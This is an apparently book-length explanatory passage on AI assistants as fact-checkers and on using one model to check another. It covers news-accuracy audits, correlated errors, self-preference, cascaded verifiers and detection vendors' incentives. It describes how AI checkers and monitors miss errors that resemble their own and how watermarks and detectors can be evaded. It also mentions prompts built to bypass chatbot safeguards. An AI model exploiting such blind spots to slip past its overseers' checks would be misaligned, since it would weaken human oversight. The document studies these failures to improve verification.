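The European Broadcasting Union organised a study with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, described in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31%, with problems such as missing or misleading citations, and 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented or outdated details. The overall figure therefore includes some answers that were correct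 but badly sourced, which may satisfy a casual reader but are no use for checking because the user can't confirm them.

NewsGuard's audits use ten false claims circulating at the time. Testers put each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a malicious request designed to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. Only the neutral question resembles an ordinary accuracy check.

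NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the share at more than 28% in January 2026. The company repeated the audit in May, but its public summary gives no rate.

The share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, but the chatbots also debunked false claims more often. In 2024 they refused to answer 31% of the time, The Decoder reports, so they must have debunked the claim about 51% of the time. By August 2025 they had web search and never refused, and they debunked the claim about 65% of the time. Search replaced refusals with both right and wrong answers, and a refusal at least lets someone checking a claim know that they need to look elsewhere.

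The choice of assistant matters too. In the August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers and Inflection's Pi in about 57%. Each chatbot was tested on ten claims with three prompts per claim, so those figures probably represent three and 17 answers out of 30, and small differences between chatbots mean little. Gemini had the second-best result, at about 17%. But it did worst of the four assistants in the EBU's study, with significant problems in 76% of answers, largely because of poor sourcing. An assistant can be fairly good at rejecting false claims and still be bad at showing where its answers come from.

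Full Fact's trial is closer to an ordinary check, because its reporters asked neutrally worded questions about claims they were investigating. Of the 39 major errors on the published list, 33 occurred before the relevant fact-check appeared and six afterwards. Most involved pictures or videos, often with a false account of where or when they were taken.

The errors on written claims were sometimes hard to spot. When asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

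As with the fake Ryanair picture, some answers improved after Full Fact published its article. Grok, for instance, dropped its false claim that a council's lease notice proved preparations for a government office in Manchester had begun before Andy Burnham was elected as an MP. But when it corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, it wrongly added that he wasn't the mayor. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission after the fact-check was online.

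Full Fact asked only about claims it was about to check, most of which were false or misleading, so the trial can't show how well assistants handle ordinary true claims.

### When assistants match human fact-checkers

Assistants do best when they can find a human fact-check of the same claim. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which range from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that they lacked enough information.

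The researchers used a score called macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of a model's uses of the label that were right, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that label that the model found. The score for one label is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that guesses evenly among the labels scores about 0.17 at most.

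Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did little better, scoring 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the Gemini models' scores, probably because they rarely found anything to cite. When the researchers instead gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

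That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy its label. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the six supplied 98% of the time. GPT-4o with ordinary web search also linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The test shows that an assistant can be very good at finding and applying a human fact-check, but it is weak evidence of how well one can judge claims nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and all the models, from 2024 and early 2025, are now old.

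Posts on X are a harder test because users ask about them within minutes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), they compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

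A later version of the study used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On these posts, asking Grok was about as informative as asking one professional fact-checker, if the standard is another fact-checker's opinion.

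Grok wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 42.1%. If professionals disagree that often, many of the posts must have been ambiguous or hard to rate. A firm "true" or "false" can therefore hide disagreement among competent people. The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated a claim true and the other false.

Wack and Warren studied Grok's replies to a 10% sample of requests from early 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". The typical reply arrived in 59 seconds. Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts, displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts users asked about, usually hours later. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish that verdict because they mostly choose false claims to check. An assistant can therefore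 help people who doubt something that is correct.

Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts. Among the posts it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This shows that Grok wasn't answering at random, but two AI systems that search the same web can make the same mistake. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, so users had little help in checking for themselves. Most of the rest mentioned unnamed reports or searches.

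AI can also write corrections that people find useful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker submitted AI-written Community Notes on X for three months. Raters with different political views judged them more favourably than human-written notes, and tended to describe them as more neutral and better sourced. The ratings measure helpfulness, not accuracy, although raters would presumably have marked down a note if they saw an obvious error in it.

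As more people use AI assistants to check claims, they could write fewer of the corrections that the assistants rely on. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which estimated what would have happened to Community Notes if X hadn't introduced Grok. In the three months after the launch, users requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend, though other changes at X could have contributed.

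### How verdicts change what people believe

A fact-check affects people only if they believe it, helping them if it is correct and harming them if it is wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested both effects on 2,159 Americans. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, and others either saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts or could choose to see them. The researchers asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it.

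ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but was unsure about most of the true ones. The table compares belief in the headlines among people who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts with belief among those who saw no fact-check.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in share who believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change |
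| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change |

ChatGPT's checks did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Its wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs, but its right ones had no clear effect. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by about 18 points, mostly by persuading people that true headlines were true. ChatGPT's checks could rarely do this because they confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines.

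Participants believed false headlines more when ChatGPT marked them "unsure", which is a problem for the advice that assistants should admit uncertainty. Some may have taken "unsure" to mean "possibly true". But only two false headlines were marked this way, so the effect may have depended on their subjects or on ChatGPT's wording. An assistant that can't tell whether a claim is true should probably explain what evidence is missing rather than call the claim possible.

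Participants who chose to see ChatGPT's verdicts were more likely to believe false headlines, even those it had correctly marked as false. This may be because they asked for verdicts mainly on headlines they were already inclined to believe, rather than because the verdicts misled them.

More recent evidence is more favorable to AI. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to some of the 1,592 Americans in their study. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When people knew which assistant had written a fact-check, their reactions to Grok's differed by political party, but their reactions to Perplexity's did not. Grok's ownership may partly explain this.

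Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people in all. Fact-checks described as AI-assisted still helped participants tell true claims from false ones. ChatGPT's poor result in 2023 therefore probably had more to do with its verdicts, which were wrong or unsure for 17 of the 20 true headlines, than with people's distrust of machines.

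## Choosing a second model that does not repeat the first one's errors

Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, but this was the same model that had made it up. Many people would now paste the answer into a second assistant. That is a better check, though how much better depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 10 of the same 100 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will also be wrong on about one of the ten questions the first model missed, and comparing the answers will expose the other nine errors. If the second model gives the same wrong answer to six of the ten, the comparison will expose only four errors, and the agreement will make the other six answers look well supported.

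### How models come to share errors

Most large models learn from much of the same public web, so a mistake that many pages repeat can end up in all of them. Companies also build several products from one base model by training it further, and each product starts with that model's gaps. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes and habits.

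In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which Stanford runs, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

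The chance figures are calculated as if each wrong answer were equally likely to be chosen. Exam questions often include one wrong answer that misleads people, and two unrelated models could both choose it, so shared lineage probably explains only part of the agreement above chance.

Some of the agreement between models comes from shared lineage. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The HELM regression implies about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two mediocre models from the same company. This may be partly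 because strong models no longer miss easy questions, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead nearly everyone or whose answer key is wrong.

A company name is also a poor guide to lineage. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of them a version of the other that can read images, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising for such closely related models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Anyone who paired those two because they came from different companies would have seen them disagree on almost none of the questions both got wrong, so comparing their answers would rarely have revealed a shared error.

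### Favouring familiar answers

Models can also rate answers that resemble their own too highly. This bias, called self-preference, affects judgments of style and quality as well as fact. Leaderboards that use a model as the judge often leave that model's own answers out of the ranking to try to avoid the bias.

Using a different model as the checker is not enough, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). In the study, nine models judged written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. It rated the smaller Qwen model higher even though that model scored 41% to Llama's 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which were marked against a key.

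To find out whether this was a general pattern, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of how alike two models are. Simple agreement would not do, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. An older measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both models are 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, then k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which is halfway between unrelated errors and errors on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

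All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Accuracy explained some of this, since the better models also tended to resemble the better judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

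A judge can favor another company's model if that model was trained on the judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, one from Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another.

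The researchers scored how much better a student did with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose a student wins 62% of its comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does. The average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 24% above it. The actual score for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. The score fell as the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data became more distant:

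| Relationship of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| One had learned from the other | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with scores of −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. This does not prove that either judge was fair, because the score only compares one judge with the other. If they shared a bias, both could overrate the same student and the score would still be near zero.

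Most developers do not disclose their training data, so someone who asks Gemini to check a small company's chatbot usually can't find out whether the chatbot was trained on Gemini's output.

### When a model checks its own answers

The checker most similar to a model is the model itself. In the medical-image test by Jin and colleagues, a model's odds of approving a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own.

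Suppose a checker accepts 30 of 100 wrong answers when another model wrote them. The odds of acceptance are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. For wrong answers the checker wrote itself, multiplying these odds by 2.32 gives 0.99, or about 50 acceptances in 100, and multiplying by 8.53 gives 3.66, or about 79. The checker is no worse at reading scans when it reviews its own answers, and the extra 20 to 49 acceptances come entirely from checking its own work.

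Jin and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer them again without seeing its first answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error. As a checking method, this approved about 90% of wrong answers, more than simply asking the model whether the answer was right. When they replaced each image with a similar one from the same collection, 66.4% of the wrong approvals and 70.4% of the right ones remained, so many verdicts did not depend on details that distinguished one image from the other.

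Wrong approvals can also compound. When the models revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model approved them.

Jin and colleagues tested small models on a hard visual task, and in a side test false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. But the same kind of pattern appears with text. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, probably because they had already done so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from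 Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Asking a current reasoning model "are you sure?" may therefore just repeat a step that has already failed.

### Why repeating a check adds so little

If each check lets through 30% of wrong answers and the checks fail independently, two checks let through 9% and five let through about 0.2%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when the checks tend to miss the same errors.

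Suppose a system releases an answer only if it passes all k checks, and that right answers always pass. The chance that a released answer is right is

r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × m_k)

Here p₀ is the share of answers that were right before any checking, and m_k is the average chance that a wrong answer passes all k checks. If the checks are independent and each lets through 30% of errors, m_k is 0.3^k. In practice, some errors are much more convincing than others, and they account for most of the average. An error that passes a single check 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five, while one that passes 10% of the time has almost no chance.

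In Han's main example, half the answers are right. Each check lets through 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Out of 500 wrong answers, the first check lets through 150. The second lets through about 76 of those, compared with 45 if it were independent, because the first check has already removed most of the easy errors. The fifth check lets through about 74% of the errors that reach it. About 25 wrong answers pass all five checks, compared with about one if the checks were independent.

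| Checks passed | Reliability if checks are independent | Reliability if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The independent and correlated figures are the same after one check, so testing a single check would not reveal the correlation. A developer who extrapolated from that test to five checks, assuming independent errors, would expect one in 400 released answers to be wrong, when about one in 20 would be. These figures assume a correlation of 0.3 and come from a model that Han tested only on synthetic data.

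Reliability in the table still creeps up with every check, because no error in that example is certain to pass. If some errors fool every related checker every time, there is a ceiling:

r_max = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × s)

where s is the share of wrong answers that no related checker ever catches. If half the answers are right and s is 10%, the ceiling is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%, and the hundredth check cannot raise it. Only a checker with different blind spots can, because it makes s smaller.

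Extra checks can also reduce reliability. Real checkers reject some right answers along with wrong ones, so after many checks the remaining answers may be mostly errors that almost always pass. This happens in one of Han's examples, where reliability rises for the first few checks and then falls, even though the checker accepts on average 67% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones.

Organisations can estimate the correlation in their own systems by collecting the generator's known errors and running the checker on each one at least twice to see how often the verdicts agree. Errors invented for the test are a poor substitute, because a checker can be good at spotting those and still miss the same real errors as the generator.

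### A new chat or a different model

Opening a new chat is the easiest change a user can make, but it probably does little by itself. The models tested by Jin and colleagues approved 71% of their errors even in fresh sessions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compared opening a new session with switching to a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Each of the 30 pieces contained five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also reviewed them.

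Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors found. Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). But on the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer than Claude, so the experiment isn't evidence that using a different model helped in itself.

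Other reasons for caution are that Song worked alone, had no raw output to check the records of Claude's reviews against, and used one of the best sets of runs for the headline comparison. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The ranges don't overlap, which is encouraging, but the same few runs appear in them repeatedly.

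Which model reviewed better seemed to depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude scored 40.7% in a new session, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 37.2%. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Each group had only ten pieces, so this is weak evidence at most. A different model can also raise its own false alarms. Some reviewers reported that tools or features did not exist when they were merely unfamiliar. A second model's claim that something does not exist therefore needs looking up, especially if the thing is new.

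Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence for using a different model. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a checker approves 90% of the right answers. If the checker also approves 40% of the wrong ones, it approves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of approved answers are right and the gain is 17 points. If it approves 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points. In their tests, gains were largest when the checker came from another model family, smaller when it was a different model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers also approved more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

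The second model also has to be good enough to catch the errors. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0–27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing its own work. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), a preprint from the company AltSlate Labs, measured this more directly on mathematics problems, using GPT-4o mini to check answers written by Qwen2.5 models of increasing size. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. Since the checker stayed the same, the likely cause is that better models make subtler errors.

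On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one model's wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted only 5–9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must also have rejected about one right answer in seven. Catching more wrong answers is worth these false alarms to a person checking one important answer, but it may not be to a company that pays for a human review after every rejection.

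How the user asks the question probably matters too. A second model that sees a confident answer may go along with it, so it makes sense to ask it the original question first and show it the other answer afterwards. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a method for developers that takes less computing. The second model reads the first one's answer, and a program measures how improbable the words are according to the second model, using the same perplexity formula as some text detectors. On a broad test of knowledge, a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one 73% of the time. The figure for the first model's own uncertainty was 59%, since a model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty. A second model of the same size was enough on those questions. On some trivia questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty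 was as good a guide or better. The researchers also report that having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two works better still, but takes much more computing.

### Asking several models to vote

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Guneet Kohli of Apple tested whether adding more models helps. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a label as right if it was the most popular choice among 100 people.

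A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes, and the first five already provided 1.96. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which slightly reduced the number of independent votes.

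When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so nine matching answers do not make an answer nearly certain. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items on which the models disagreed.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favors the best model, because Kohli could identify it only by marking all nine models against the right answers. The average model was right about 67.5% of the time, so a user who didn't know which model to choose would have gained 4 or 5 points by using the vote.

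Some of the "errors" were also matters of interpretation, since Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs that people disagree about. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same company had only slightly higher correlations than pairs from different ones, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models Kohli tested are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. This means that when one was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the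 time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. Together, the three models were worth 1.4 independent votes.

Across all six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs within Google's Gemini family. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checkers from another family help most. But Lu and colleagues tested open models that varied widely in ability, and they measured how a checker treats a particular model's answers. Switching to a checker from another family probably removes the extra leniency a model shows towards its own mistakes. At least among the strongest models, though, most still fail on the same hard cases, whichever company built them.

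Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five of them to the six leading models doubled the number of independent votes the panel was worth, from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% reached by GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the leading models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the same three. An independent judge is useful only if it is also fairly accurate; adding a coin toss, for example, would not improve a panel, even though it is independent of every model.

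Even a different type of model can repeat the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a decision model called Jev with panels of chat models that graded answers on a scale. No panel clearly beat its best member on any of seven datasets. On 82 of the 83 items that Jev got wrong with high confidence, the median grade from three chat models matched Jev's wrong grade. Such close agreement could also mean that some of the reference grades were wrong.

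### Bringing in evidence from outside

A check is much stronger when its outcome depends on something other than a model's opinion. Jin and colleagues partly achieved this with a single model. The model answers the question again without access to its first answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about the visible feature that would decide between them. A fresh session then receives only the image and that question, and records what is there. The method keeps the first answer only if the recorded observation supports it.

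This cut the false acceptance rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the next best method tested. It also made the checker reject more right answers. The published averages imply that the new method approved about 62% of right answers, while ordinary self-checking approved about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. If half the answers were right to begin with, an answer approved by the new method would have a 61% chance of being right, compared with 54% for ordinary self-checking. The new method is better but still far from dependable, probably because the same model still had to read the scan.

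Some tasks allow a check that doesn't rely on a model's perception or memory. A person can run a piece of code or substitute a proposed solution into an equation. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic, where it can be much easier than solving. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, however long the puzzle took to solve. Checking helped least with factual recall, because a model needs the same information to confirm a date as to supply it. If neither model has that information, someone has to look up the date in a source.

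Measuring a checker's accuracy also requires outside evidence, because any error the checker misses is left out of the statistics it produces. Rajput and colleagues ran a system in which GPT-4o mini checked a smaller model's answers and a stronger model's corrections became new training data. By the checker's count, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong, and that figure stayed flat throughout. The true error rate, which the researchers could calculate because they had the correct answers, ranged from 14% to 32%. They ran the experiment only once, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

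### Which second check suits which job

For code and calculations, running a test is usually better than asking any second model. Where no test exists, Song's results give some support to using two reviews, one by the same model in a new session and one by a strong model from another developer. The reviews are more useful as a combined list of possible faults than as votes, because a programmer can then check a fault that only one reviewer noticed, which a majority vote would discard. This difference helps explain why a second reviewer added so much in Song's experiment while eight extra judges added almost nothing in Kohli's.

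For checking factual claims in an essay or article, a second assistant is most useful for finding sources the reader can open. Its agreement without a source is weak evidence that a claim is true, particularly if both assistants are leading models and the claim is obscure. A small free model is a poor choice for this job because it will be wrong more often, even if its errors overlap less with the first assistant's.

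Some questions can't be settled by running a test or checking a source, such as whether an argument is consistent or which of two summaries is fairer. The best available check for these is a strong model from another developer that gives its own view before seeing the first model's. The second model should not be one known to have learned from the first. A third or fourth opinion may be worth the small cost, but opinions beyond about the fifth add almost nothing.

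An organisation that checks thousands of answers can do better by testing checkers itself than by following general rules. With a few hundred answers that people have already marked, it can measure how often each checker accepts the generator's real errors and which checkers fail on the same ones. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 items. Without such a test, counting every vote as separate evidence can mislead. When Hossain and colleagues counted ten judges' votes this way, one set of responses looked significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a sounder test found no significant difference.

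For an individual user, disagreement between models is often the most informative result. If two assistants give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, and the user knows which claim to look up. Two image detectors, however, may disagree only because they use different definitions of "AI-made".

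## Asking who runs the checker and what they gain

Most checkers belong to companies with a stake in the verdict, and pairing checkers from different companies does little to address that conflict of interest. There is little evidence that any of these companies has altered a verdict to suit itself, but much better evidence that commercial interests affect which checks exist, who may use them and how sellers advertise them.

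### Companies that sell on both sides

Google, OpenAI and Meta all make generators and offer tools for recognising what those generators produce. OpenAI's checks are free, both on its public site and through its Content Provenance API, which lets other programs run them. It offers higher limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers and similar users, but not to businesses that want to resell the checks or use them against fraud. The company therefore gains mainly in indirect ways, such as by satisfying regulators and reassuring customers who worry about fakes.

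Writing-tool companies have a more direct conflict, because they can sell both a detector and a tool that rewrites the text it flags. Grammarly, whose software drafts and corrects text, released a set of AI agents in August 2025, including a detector and a paraphraser. QuillBot offers a detector, a paraphraser and a "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to sound more like a person's. A student whose essay gets a high AI score can move straight to a tool that may lower it. A company can also tune its rewriter against its own detector, so a low score after the rewrite is weak evidence of how another company's detector would score the essay.

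Turnitin sells AI detection to universities. In 2025 it added Clarity, a writing space where students can use an AI assistant within limits their teacher sets. The teacher can also review how the draft developed. Turnitin therefore has an interest in students using AI to write as well as in detecting it. But Clarity records what its assistant contributed, which is better evidence than a detector's score.

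Vendors such as Pangram and GPTZero depend mainly on selling detection tools. Their customers include platforms such as the newsletter host Substack, which has built in Pangram's tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). These vendors have no popular generator to protect, but their business improves when people worry about AI content.

| Who runs the checker | Examples | Main business | What could tempt the company |
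|---|---|---|---|
| Generator maker | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Generators and the products around them | Keeping its users' content from being exposed |
| Writing-tool company | Grammarly, QuillBot | Drafting and rewriting | Raising an alarm that its rewriter can settle |
| Education company | Turnitin | Software for schools and universities | Finding enough AI use to justify the licence, while presenting its own AI help as safe |
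| Independent vendor | Pangram, GPTZero | Detection | Exaggerating the problem or the product's accuracy |

### The case for letting the maker check

The maker of an AI generator holds the watermark key, so it can test for a pattern it put there instead of guessing from style. Outsiders can't reconstruct this evidence. The maker has a good reason to keep the key secret, because anyone who had it could add the watermark to text a person wrote or edit AI text until the watermark was gone. Even a public checking site helps forgers a little, since they can keep altering a file until the site finds nothing.

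The maker of a model can also check a passage against its logs of generated text. In 2023 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google used a program to search 15 million stored AI passages for any close in meaning to the one being checked. Depending on the setting, the program recognised 80% to 97% of AI passages that software had paraphrased, while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Watermarks are much less reliable when text is reworded. In OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

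Searching logs poses a serious privacy risk, though. The company would have to keep everything its model wrote, and a stranger could use the search to find out whether somebody had discussed a particular text with a chatbot. OpenAI's watermark detector doesn't reveal the user or the conversation.

Reputation gives makers another reason to check well. Google changed its tools after Schenk and Full Fact published faults in them, and a company with less public attention might not have done so. The EBU suggests that companies may also have had the November 2026 US midterm elections in mind when they released detection tools, and Meta named AI transparency as one of its election priorities. But good publicity for the checker can distract from the generator's role. When a SynthID mark exposed the false picture of Mitch McConnell, The Next Web credited Google's watermark with the debunking in its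 headline, although a tool that adds that watermark had helped make the picture.

Makers can also check at a scale that few others could afford, and build the check into products people already use. This is a strong reason to have them check their own output, but a much weaker reason to rely on them alone. A newspaper usually wants to know whether any AI made a picture, and OpenAI's tools are not designed to recognise content from other companies' models.

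### How interest could bend a check

The simplest way for an AI company to avoid an awkward result is to offer no detection tool. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 companies whose products make pictures, video or audio, including large companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and smaller ones such as Midjourney, ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public tool, although new laws in California and the EU had just taken effect. Some of the seven may just have been late, but either way a person with a suspicious picture can't get an answer from them.

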